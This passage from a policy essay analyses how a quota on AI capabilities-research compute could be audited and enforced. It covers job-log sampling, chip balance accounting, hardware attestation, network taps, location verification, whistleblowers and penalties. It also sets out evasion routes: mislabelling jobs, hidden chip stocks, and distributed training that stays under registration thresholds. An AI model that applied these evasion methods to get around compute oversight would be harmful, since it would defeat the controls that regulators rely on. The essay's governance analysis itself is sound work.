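| Other service to customers | 403.2 | 56% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 79.2 | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 79.2 | 11% |
| Idle | 50.4 | 7% |

The top two rows count towards the quota, so this company is exactly at a 15 percent limit. If the regulator left idle chips out of the total, the company's share for the same month would be 16.1 percent, which is over the limit. The auditor therefore has to check the idle chips as carefully as the busy ones.

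After the audit, the company publishes the shares and the sample of exempt projects, along with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It doesn't publish the job log. Lifland considers publication desirable but not strictly necessary, since a regulator could enforce a limit with the audit alone. Publication helps most before any law exists, because competitors are more likely to slow down if they can see that others have.

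Larsen and Dean would start by putting the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, though that law's penalties are too small to matter much to a frontier developer. They want to move the figures, as soon as possible, into financial disclosures or under a regulation with penalties large enough to deter false reports. They expect such liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures before reporting them, though some executives might still lie and some staff might deceive the executives.

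### What the auditor tests

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks. One is to confirm that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed allocation. The other is to confirm that the company isn't using any compute the auditor can't see.

A log can't show that jobs are missing from it, so the auditor has to compare its total with evidence that the company's own software didn't produce. For rented chips, the cloud provider's bills record the type of chip and the hours. This is a strong check on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips. For Google, which owns its chips, an auditor would need purchase records and readings from power meters. In the example, a 5 percent gap between the log and the expected total would be 36 million hours, as much as 50,000 H100s running all month. That is a third of the company's research allowance, so even small gaps need an explanation.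 (Whether the company has other data centres that it never declared is a separate problem.)

The auditor can look for false labels by drawing jobs at random in proportion to their chip-hours, reading the code and data, and interviewing the people responsible. Sampling causes little error. If 15 percent of the compute went to capabilities research, a random sample of 5,000 chip-hours would usually give an estimate between 14 and 16 percent. Judgement is the bigger difficulty, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a project improves capabilities. A larger sample wouldn't reduce such disagreements, though written precedents might.

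For customer traffic, the log marks exchanges that feed into training. The auditor can check the marks by tracing where the datasets in the company's training jobs came from. Larsen and Dean would also have the company state explicitly in each report that it isn't misclassifying capabilities research or getting outsiders to do it. They worry that a company under pressure could drift into both without anyone deciding to deceive. The statement gives someone inside the company a reason to check, and makes it easier to hold the company responsible if the statement is false.

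Quotas make compute structuring less of a problem. This is the practice of splitting or modifying workloads to stay below a threshold on single training runs. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect it. Under a quota, developers gain nothing by splitting a job, because the auditor adds up all the parts.

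### How much error to expect

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would put companies under great pressure to evade it. They think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is a judgement, since VCAD is still a proposal and nobody has tested it.

How much a 6 percent error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of the reported share, a company that reports 15 percent might really be using 15.9 percent, which hardly matters. If it is six percentage points of the company's total compute, the true share could be 21 percent, and the company would do 40 percent more research than the quota allows. For a company that spent 66 percent of its compute on capabilities before the quota and triples its compute every year, this would shorten the delay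 from about 16 months to between 12 and 13, so the quota would keep most of its effect.

Setting the limit at 9 percent to be safe would punish companies with accurate records. It would be better to start with a looser limit and tighten it as audits improve, provided the early audits happen before the limit is urgently needed.

### Technical checks

Auditors who read logs rely on the company's software to record compute use accurately. Several proposed checks would instead take evidence from the chips or the equipment around them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built, and that combining several would make up for the weaknesses of each.

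The most intuitive technical check is to run part of a declared job again. The auditor takes the code and data, repeats a sample of the work on secure chips, and compares the output with the claimed result. Repeating a thousandth of the month's work in the example would take 720,000 H100-hours, or 1,000 H100s running for a month. The check works only if the same inputs reliably give the same outputs. They may not, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a researcher who tested this reports that runs can be repeated even on different hardware, and that the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 is fully deterministic. Another participant, who had been sceptical, conceded the point for inference.

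A successful repeat shows that the job ran as described but doesn't rule out undeclared jobs, so Baker and colleagues would combine it with their check of the declared total against power use and other physical signals. That check requires a good estimate of how efficiently each job should have run, which is still an open research problem.

Network taps would record the data that chips exchange so that it could be checked against the declared job. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, while the strongest need new hardware around the chips. The recordings would contain valuable secrets, so the analysis would take place on a small cluster that both sides could physically secure. The unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list include how to design suitable taps and how to prove that a cluster ran only the claimed work.

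With secure hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Some chips already have such features for ordinary cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project thinks a company would find it hard to break attestation without physically tampering with its own data centres, and considers such tampering unlikely. States would find it much harder to trust chips that a rival may have designed or altered, and insecure chips might have to be replaced.

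On-chip metering would count a chip's operations and could stop the chip when it reached a licensed amount. Ansari compares three designs. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and ten thousand would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The second puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure between the chip and the outside world, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The third adapts the performance counters that H100s already have, and is the cheapest. Ansari thinks it would be good enough for domestic rules if the data centre's operator cooperates, but he rates it the weakest against a hostile operator.

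This kind of meter suits an absolute cap better than a share quota, because a count of operations doesn't show what they were for.

A last option is to make whole data centres suitable only for inference. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a copy of a finished model can run on a small group of chips, so engineers could restrict the connections between groups. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that developers should be able to prove. Inference-only data centres would help enforce a treaty against new training runs. They would not be enough to enforce a quota after AGI, because AI systems that do research also run as inference, and an auditor would still need to know whom the inference served.

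Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Baker and colleagues don't use a common scale but describe what each layer still lacks:

| Check | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Currently deployable, though each provider sees only its own chips | Ansari |
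| Classifiers that recognise AI training | Deployable where the operator cooperates, near-term where it doesn't | Ansari |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work | Ansari |
| On-chip metering | Requires research and development: 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years to spread widely | Ansari |
| Secure hardware attestation | Some features common, with severe security problems unsolved | Baker and colleagues |
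| Network taps | Suitable devices and analysis still to be developed | Baker and colleagues |
| Re-running samples, with sensors | Technical problems unsolved, secure clusters still to be built | Baker and colleagues |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |

Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. If such a classifier made mistakes equally often in both directions, it would label 18.5 percent of a company's work as training when the true share was 15 percent. It also only separates training from other computing, whereas enforcing a quota requires separating capabilities research from everything else. No one has published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

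If chip companies had started developing metered chips in April 2026, when Ansari's survey came out, the chips would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. The AI Futures Project expects AI to fully automate software engineering before then, so a quota that begins when that happens will probably have to work with older chips.

### Auditing a company

For domestic rules, the AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough. If the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough even without auditors. This is plausible because a government has powers over a company that it lacks over another state. It can demand records, question staff under oath, and fine or prosecute people when it discovers a false report months later.

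Auditors can have different levels of access. At the lowest level, they see only what a company publishes. At the next, they can put general questions to the company or have it run benchmarks, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. With employee-level access, they can look through internal systems themselves, and embedded auditors work inside the company. Companies have moved quickly to higher levels of access. *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October and kept no veto over what they publish. By December, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

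An evaluator with this access could read job logs and code, but a company that invites an evaluator can also ask it to leave, so a quota needs an auditor with a legal right to stay. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify independent auditors, as it approves the societies that inspect ships. But shipowners usually choose and pay their own inspectors, so a regulator would do better to assign the auditor itself. A government agency could also carry out the audits, though it might first need new powers from Congress.

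The US government has already made an outside auditor part of an AI chip deployment abroad. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy is the US Commerce Department's approved security consultant for a set of AI chips at KAUST, a Saudi university. The firm has an interest in more such work, and checking a site's security is easier than deciding what a research project is for.

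Whistleblowers are useful because a large violation involves many people. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87 percent if 100 people know, but only 18 percent if 10 do. Automated research would reduce the number of people who know, because a few managers could direct work that now takes hundreds of researchers. Whistleblowing, the method that is most ready today, may therefore become less effective just when a quota matters most, and auditors would need to read the records of AI agents as well as talk to staff.

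Whistleblower protection may also be the easiest part to pass into law. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports some signs, though not clear ones, that such protection could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

### Auditing a rival state

A state that wants to break a treaty has resources that a company lacks. It can control the buildings, influence the supply of chips, use its intelligence services and punish whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that an international quota needs more robust hardware-based checks, such as network taps, and preferably a tested way to convert data centres to inference only. Without that preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a time. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, similarly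 concludes that verification tools would let data centres turn back on under a treaty to pause training.

More optimistic assessments mostly concern easier cases. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what can be verified today or in the near future. That is reasonable for a cooperative company with cloud bills and open logs. Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify each other's compliance with confidence, but that determined states could get around the technical layers of verification until research makes substantial progress.

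Speed is another difficulty. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for rules covering the use of thousands of chips over several months. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that even a few days could be too slow under a treaty like Plan A, because an intelligence explosion might be over, or the violator might have copied its new models elsewhere, before anyone reacted. Forethought also doubts that any system can be highly reliable if a state can set millions of expert-level AIs to search it for weaknesses, and proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work. A fortnightly report is therefore adequate for a domestic quota, under which a company that cheats can still be punished afterwards, but too slow for an agreement in which a single violation could decide the outcome.

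Imperfect checks can still be useful. Ansari argues that hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. A broken seal is a signal for the other side to respond, so how well this works depends on whether there is still time to do so.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey led from Oxford, notes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether it can be verified, so work on the tools can't wait for a treaty. In August 2026 IFP proposed a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, shared hardware for testing them, prize competitions and one fully verifiable data centre. That these modest first steps are still needed suggests the technology is far from ready for use between rivals.

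### The surveillance objection

Checking how a company uses its chips means handling records about its customers. If AI comes to do most office work, those records will include medical questions, legal drafts, business plans and private conversations. A government able to monitor all inference could then see most economic activity.

An auditor needs less of this information to check a quota on research compute than to check some other rules. To confirm that a job served a customer, the auditor needs to know the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the data went into training, but seldom needs to read the text itself. A waiting period for new models is more intrusive, because the auditor must also check what outside customers do with them. Plan A is more intrusive still, because it uses AI monitors and limits unrecorded inference. Network taps raise privacy concerns under any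 rule. The AI Futures Project accepts that a naive version could harm users' privacy, but thinks technical measures may reduce the harm.

Baker and colleagues propose several such protections. Verification would cover only large-scale computing, leaving out small users. Devices would analyse data and report whether the rules had been followed without revealing the data. Both sides would vet the taps and sensors, and no single party could use them to shut down chips. The AI Futures Project adds that AI auditors could read sensitive records and then have their memories wiped, which is impossible with a human. Someone would still have to verify that the auditors disclosed only their verdict.

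These protections are sensible, but the government that promises them could also remove them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could concentrate information and power, and IFP's worry about misuse applies especially here. A new administration could change what a tap records without installing anything, much as the Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Framework by announcement. A law could require a court order for access to customers' data, and a treaty could require both countries' consent, but neither would stop a government willing to ignore it.

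The safest protection against surveillance is to collect less data. A domestic quota can rely on job logs, cloud bills and auditors who sample a few thousand jobs, without tapping every connection or permanently storing conversations. A treaty between rivals can't rely on such limited monitoring, so people who fear surveillance have more reason to object to Plan A than to a 15 percent limit on American companies.

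## Compute outside the count: undeclared clusters, distributed training and other countries

An auditor inside a declared data centre can't see chips that a company or country never reported. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of an AI treaty into watching known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden old ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. If inspectors can track all new chips, though, the search only has to succeed once, when the agreement begins, because nobody can add to a hidden stock afterwards.

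In a comparison of eight proposals, two have no measure for finding hidden chips, including Keep the Future Human. This omission matters less for Keep the Future Human's cap of 10^27 FLOP than it would for MIRI's cap of 10^24, because a run that broke the higher cap would need far more hardware, which is harder to hide.

### A balance of chips

The simplest estimate treats chips like money in a set of accounts:

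undeclared = made − retired − declared

Production is the easiest part to check. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so regulators could compare two sets of sales records. Suppose they start from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The other figures in this example are invented:

| | H100-equivalents | Error |
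|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.0 million | 3%, or 600,000 |
| Retired | 0.6 million | A third, or 200,000 |
| Declared | 19.0 million | 1%, or 190,000 |
| Undeclared | 0.4 million | 660,000 |

The last error assumes that the other three are independent. The balance suggests 400,000 hidden chips, but the true number could be anything from zero to about a million. At 40 percent utilisation, 400,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 36 days. They could also run about 8 million AI workers, using the earlier rough estimate of 20 per chip. This second use may matter more after AGI.

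Timing can cause even larger errors. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company takes delivery. If owners declared only running chips, 4 to 8 million of the 20 million would be missing from the count for innocent reasons. Regulators would need to check serial numbers in warehouses as well as data centres.

Public records are much less complete than this example assumes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The number of smuggled chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

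Governments could do better by demanding sales records and questioning buyers. Even so, the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss only 1.5 percent of existing chips, which would be hard to achieve. That is 300,000 chips out of 20 million, half of the production error in the example. At the growth rate used earlier, the stock would reach 135 million by the end of 2027, and 1.5 percent would be 2 million.

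### Looking for the buildings

Inspectors can also search for sites that might house hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. At 40 percent utilisation, a site of that size would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations but less than three days to perform 10^24. Satellites can therefore help enforce a cap near the frontier but are nearly useless for a cap as low as MIRI's.

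The same site will also hold more computing power each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so 10 megawatts would support about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years. Inspectors could check electricity grids for unexplained demand, but a state might generate its own power. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need only about 130 megawatts.

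Spies and whistleblowers can find sites that satellites miss. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material, by combining intercepted communications, human sources, infrared images and chip supply records. It argues that these agencies will have to do much of the checking if governments want a deal before verification technology is ready.

Treaties can provide for short-notice inspections to confirm suspicions. The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need almost 28 years to visit each of the roughly 500 data centres that exceeded 10 megawatts in a 2023 estimate, so inspections can't replace the search for undeclared clusters.

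### Training across many sites

Newer training methods need much less communication between chips, so chips in different places can train the same model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether this would let developers escape compute limits. Its main test case is a draft treaty from MIRI, where Rahman works.

The largest published run of the kind Rahman studies, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total and less than half of the MIRI draft's cap. But Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold within two years without using any site large enough to need registration. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

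Connecting the sites would still break MIRI's rules on clusters, but the rules are hard to enforce if inspectors don't know about the connection. The 16-chip limit was supposed to guarantee a minimum time, but it does so only for an isolated cluster.

The threat is much more convincing for low caps than for high ones. Rahman took the main efficiency estimates from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and extrapolated far beyond that. Even if the extrapolation is right, the simulated 10^26 run produces a model only as good as one from an efficient conventional run of about 2 × 10^25. Nobody would spend $3.8 billion on that to avoid California's paperwork, but someone might spend $1.6 million to get around a ban.

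Rahman rates the possible countermeasures as follows:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on the memory of unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
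| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |

The MIRI draft measures clusters only by processing speed. Rahman would amend it to also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites would require more purchases and staff, giving people more chances to notice or report the operation. Whistleblowing might remain useful even after AI systems replace most researchers, because people would still have to install and repair the machines.

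Rahman also recommends financial investigations. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips leaves invoices and bank transfers, even if it splits up the purchases. A state can hide such spending more easily, and none of the measures gets a high rating against states.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each chip, who buys it and when someone scraps it. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten compares this to American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies but hardly amount to a surveillance state. The comparison is fair for the registry, though not for Plan A's monitoring of what the chips do.

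Location verification would check that a registered chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can respond to correctly, then times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. That is often precise enough to rule out a country, but not to identify a building. If many chips stopped replying at once, regulators would at least know that something was wrong.

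The United States had only parts of such a system in 2026. The H200 rule's checks on customers cover only certain chips going to China and Macau, and the proposed Chip Security Act would add location checks for exported chips. Rahman reports that the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations. The act is modelled on a financial regulator's programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Rahman would also reward people who report forbidden training runs.

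Location-tracking products have also fallen short of what a treaty would need. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it was developing optional software that could report its chips' locations, starting with the Blackwell generation. This may help an honest company track its chips, but a smuggler won't install it. Rahman says that mandatory location checks don't exist on current hardware and that many older chips can't be upgraded to support them.

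Rapid growth in the world's chip stock makes this gap less serious over time. If every chip sold from January 2028 supported location checks and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, older chips would make up at most 38 percent of it after one year and 15 percent after two. But they could still total up to 135 million H100-equivalents, enough for a great deal of forbidden research.

### If only one country slows down

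A perfect count of American chips would not limit what China does with its own. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are 4 to 8 months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave them less to copy. Weak security at American companies also makes it easier to steal their models and methods.

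A simple calculation shows how much depends on copying. Take a lead of six months and measure each country's pace relative to its current pace:

months to catch up = lead ÷ (China's pace − American pace)

| China's pace if America slows | United States halts | United States continues at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | Never |
| 0.75 | 8 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months |

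The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year corresponds to the top row. A quota that cut the American share of compute from 66 to 15 percent might halve the pace of American research. If the estimate is right, the United States would lose little or none of its lead as a result. If China doesn't depend on American progress at all, the same slowdown would eliminate the lead in a year. The calculation also assumes steady progress. If China automated AI research while the United States held back, China's pace could rise far above 1.

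American spending supports the more optimistic view. In testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. IFP's estimate of an 8-month lag, which covers Chinese and open-weight models, is at the top of the AI Futures Project's range. But IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It also warned that limiting only American companies could put those companies at a disadvantage.

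A critic of Plan A, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is unsure whether the US lead over China will grow or shrink, and points to China's advantages in electricity, batteries and robots. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) similarly argues that Washington's focus on chips, frontier models and cloud computing makes the United States look stronger than it would in a comparison that included raw materials, 6G networks and AI on everyday devices. China's strengths in these areas probably matter less for automating AI research than for spreading AI through an economy, although plentiful electricity helps with both. They could also make China less afraid of falling behind and so less interested in a treaty. A Plan A co-author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would be more interested in a deal.

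The AI Futures Project still favours the United States slowing down alone if necessary. China might follow because it also worries about safety, and the experience would help if the two countries negotiated later. The United States could also speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. The group suggests adjusting its proposed risk limit to China's behaviour, and a compute quota could work the same way, tightening if China adopted similar limits and loosening if it raced ahead. But the group thinks slowing down alone could gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement might gain decades.

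### Penalties for breaking the rules

Penalties on a company have to outweigh what it gains by cheating, allowing for the chance that nobody catches it:

minimum fine = gain from cheating ÷ chance of detection

Suppose a company secretly spends a year using an extra 100,000 H100-equivalents for research. At the permit price of $10,000 in the earlier example, the research is worth $1 billion. If auditors have a 50 percent chance of finding it, the fine must be at least $2 billion to deter this. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, and the EU's 3 percent of turnover would reach $2 billion only for a company with revenue of about $67 billion or more. A company that expected to build the first AGI might risk even that, so regulators would also need the power to cut off its compute, which is easiest when the company rents its chips.

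A country can't be fined so easily, but other countries can stop selling it chips and chipmaking machines. If a country held 10 percent of the world's stock of chips and received no more while the total grew 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall to about 4 percent after one year and 1.5 percent after two. This punishment works slowly, and it weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Chips that needed regular licence renewals would make it faster, since they would stop working when their licences expired.

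Plan A goes further by proposing "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought explains that the United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where its chips would work only while receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would accept similar arrangements, with data centres in Canada. If either country broke the agreement, the other could disable the violator's chips or destroy its data centres without attacking its home territory. The threat is meant to stop either country from suddenly racing ahead using all the compute built up under the agreement.

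In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own and that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make the situation stable. A government that feared losing its chips might strike first or try to seize them. Friedman adds that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than the US economy did, China could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips, even if nobody had cheated.

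Ambiguous evidence makes this worse. As a rough illustration, suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of cheating each year, and monitors catch 80 percent of real breaches but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of honest years. Only about 30 percent of alarms would then be real. Over ten honest years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 65 percent. The balance of chips described above could easily produce a false alarm, since a bookkeeping error might look like half a million missing processors.

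A safer agreement would start with questions and a short-notice inspection, then pause a few data centres before disabling all of them. Withholding the "continue" messages that chips need to keep running suits this approach because it is reversible, unlike destroying a building. But each step also gives a real violator more time.
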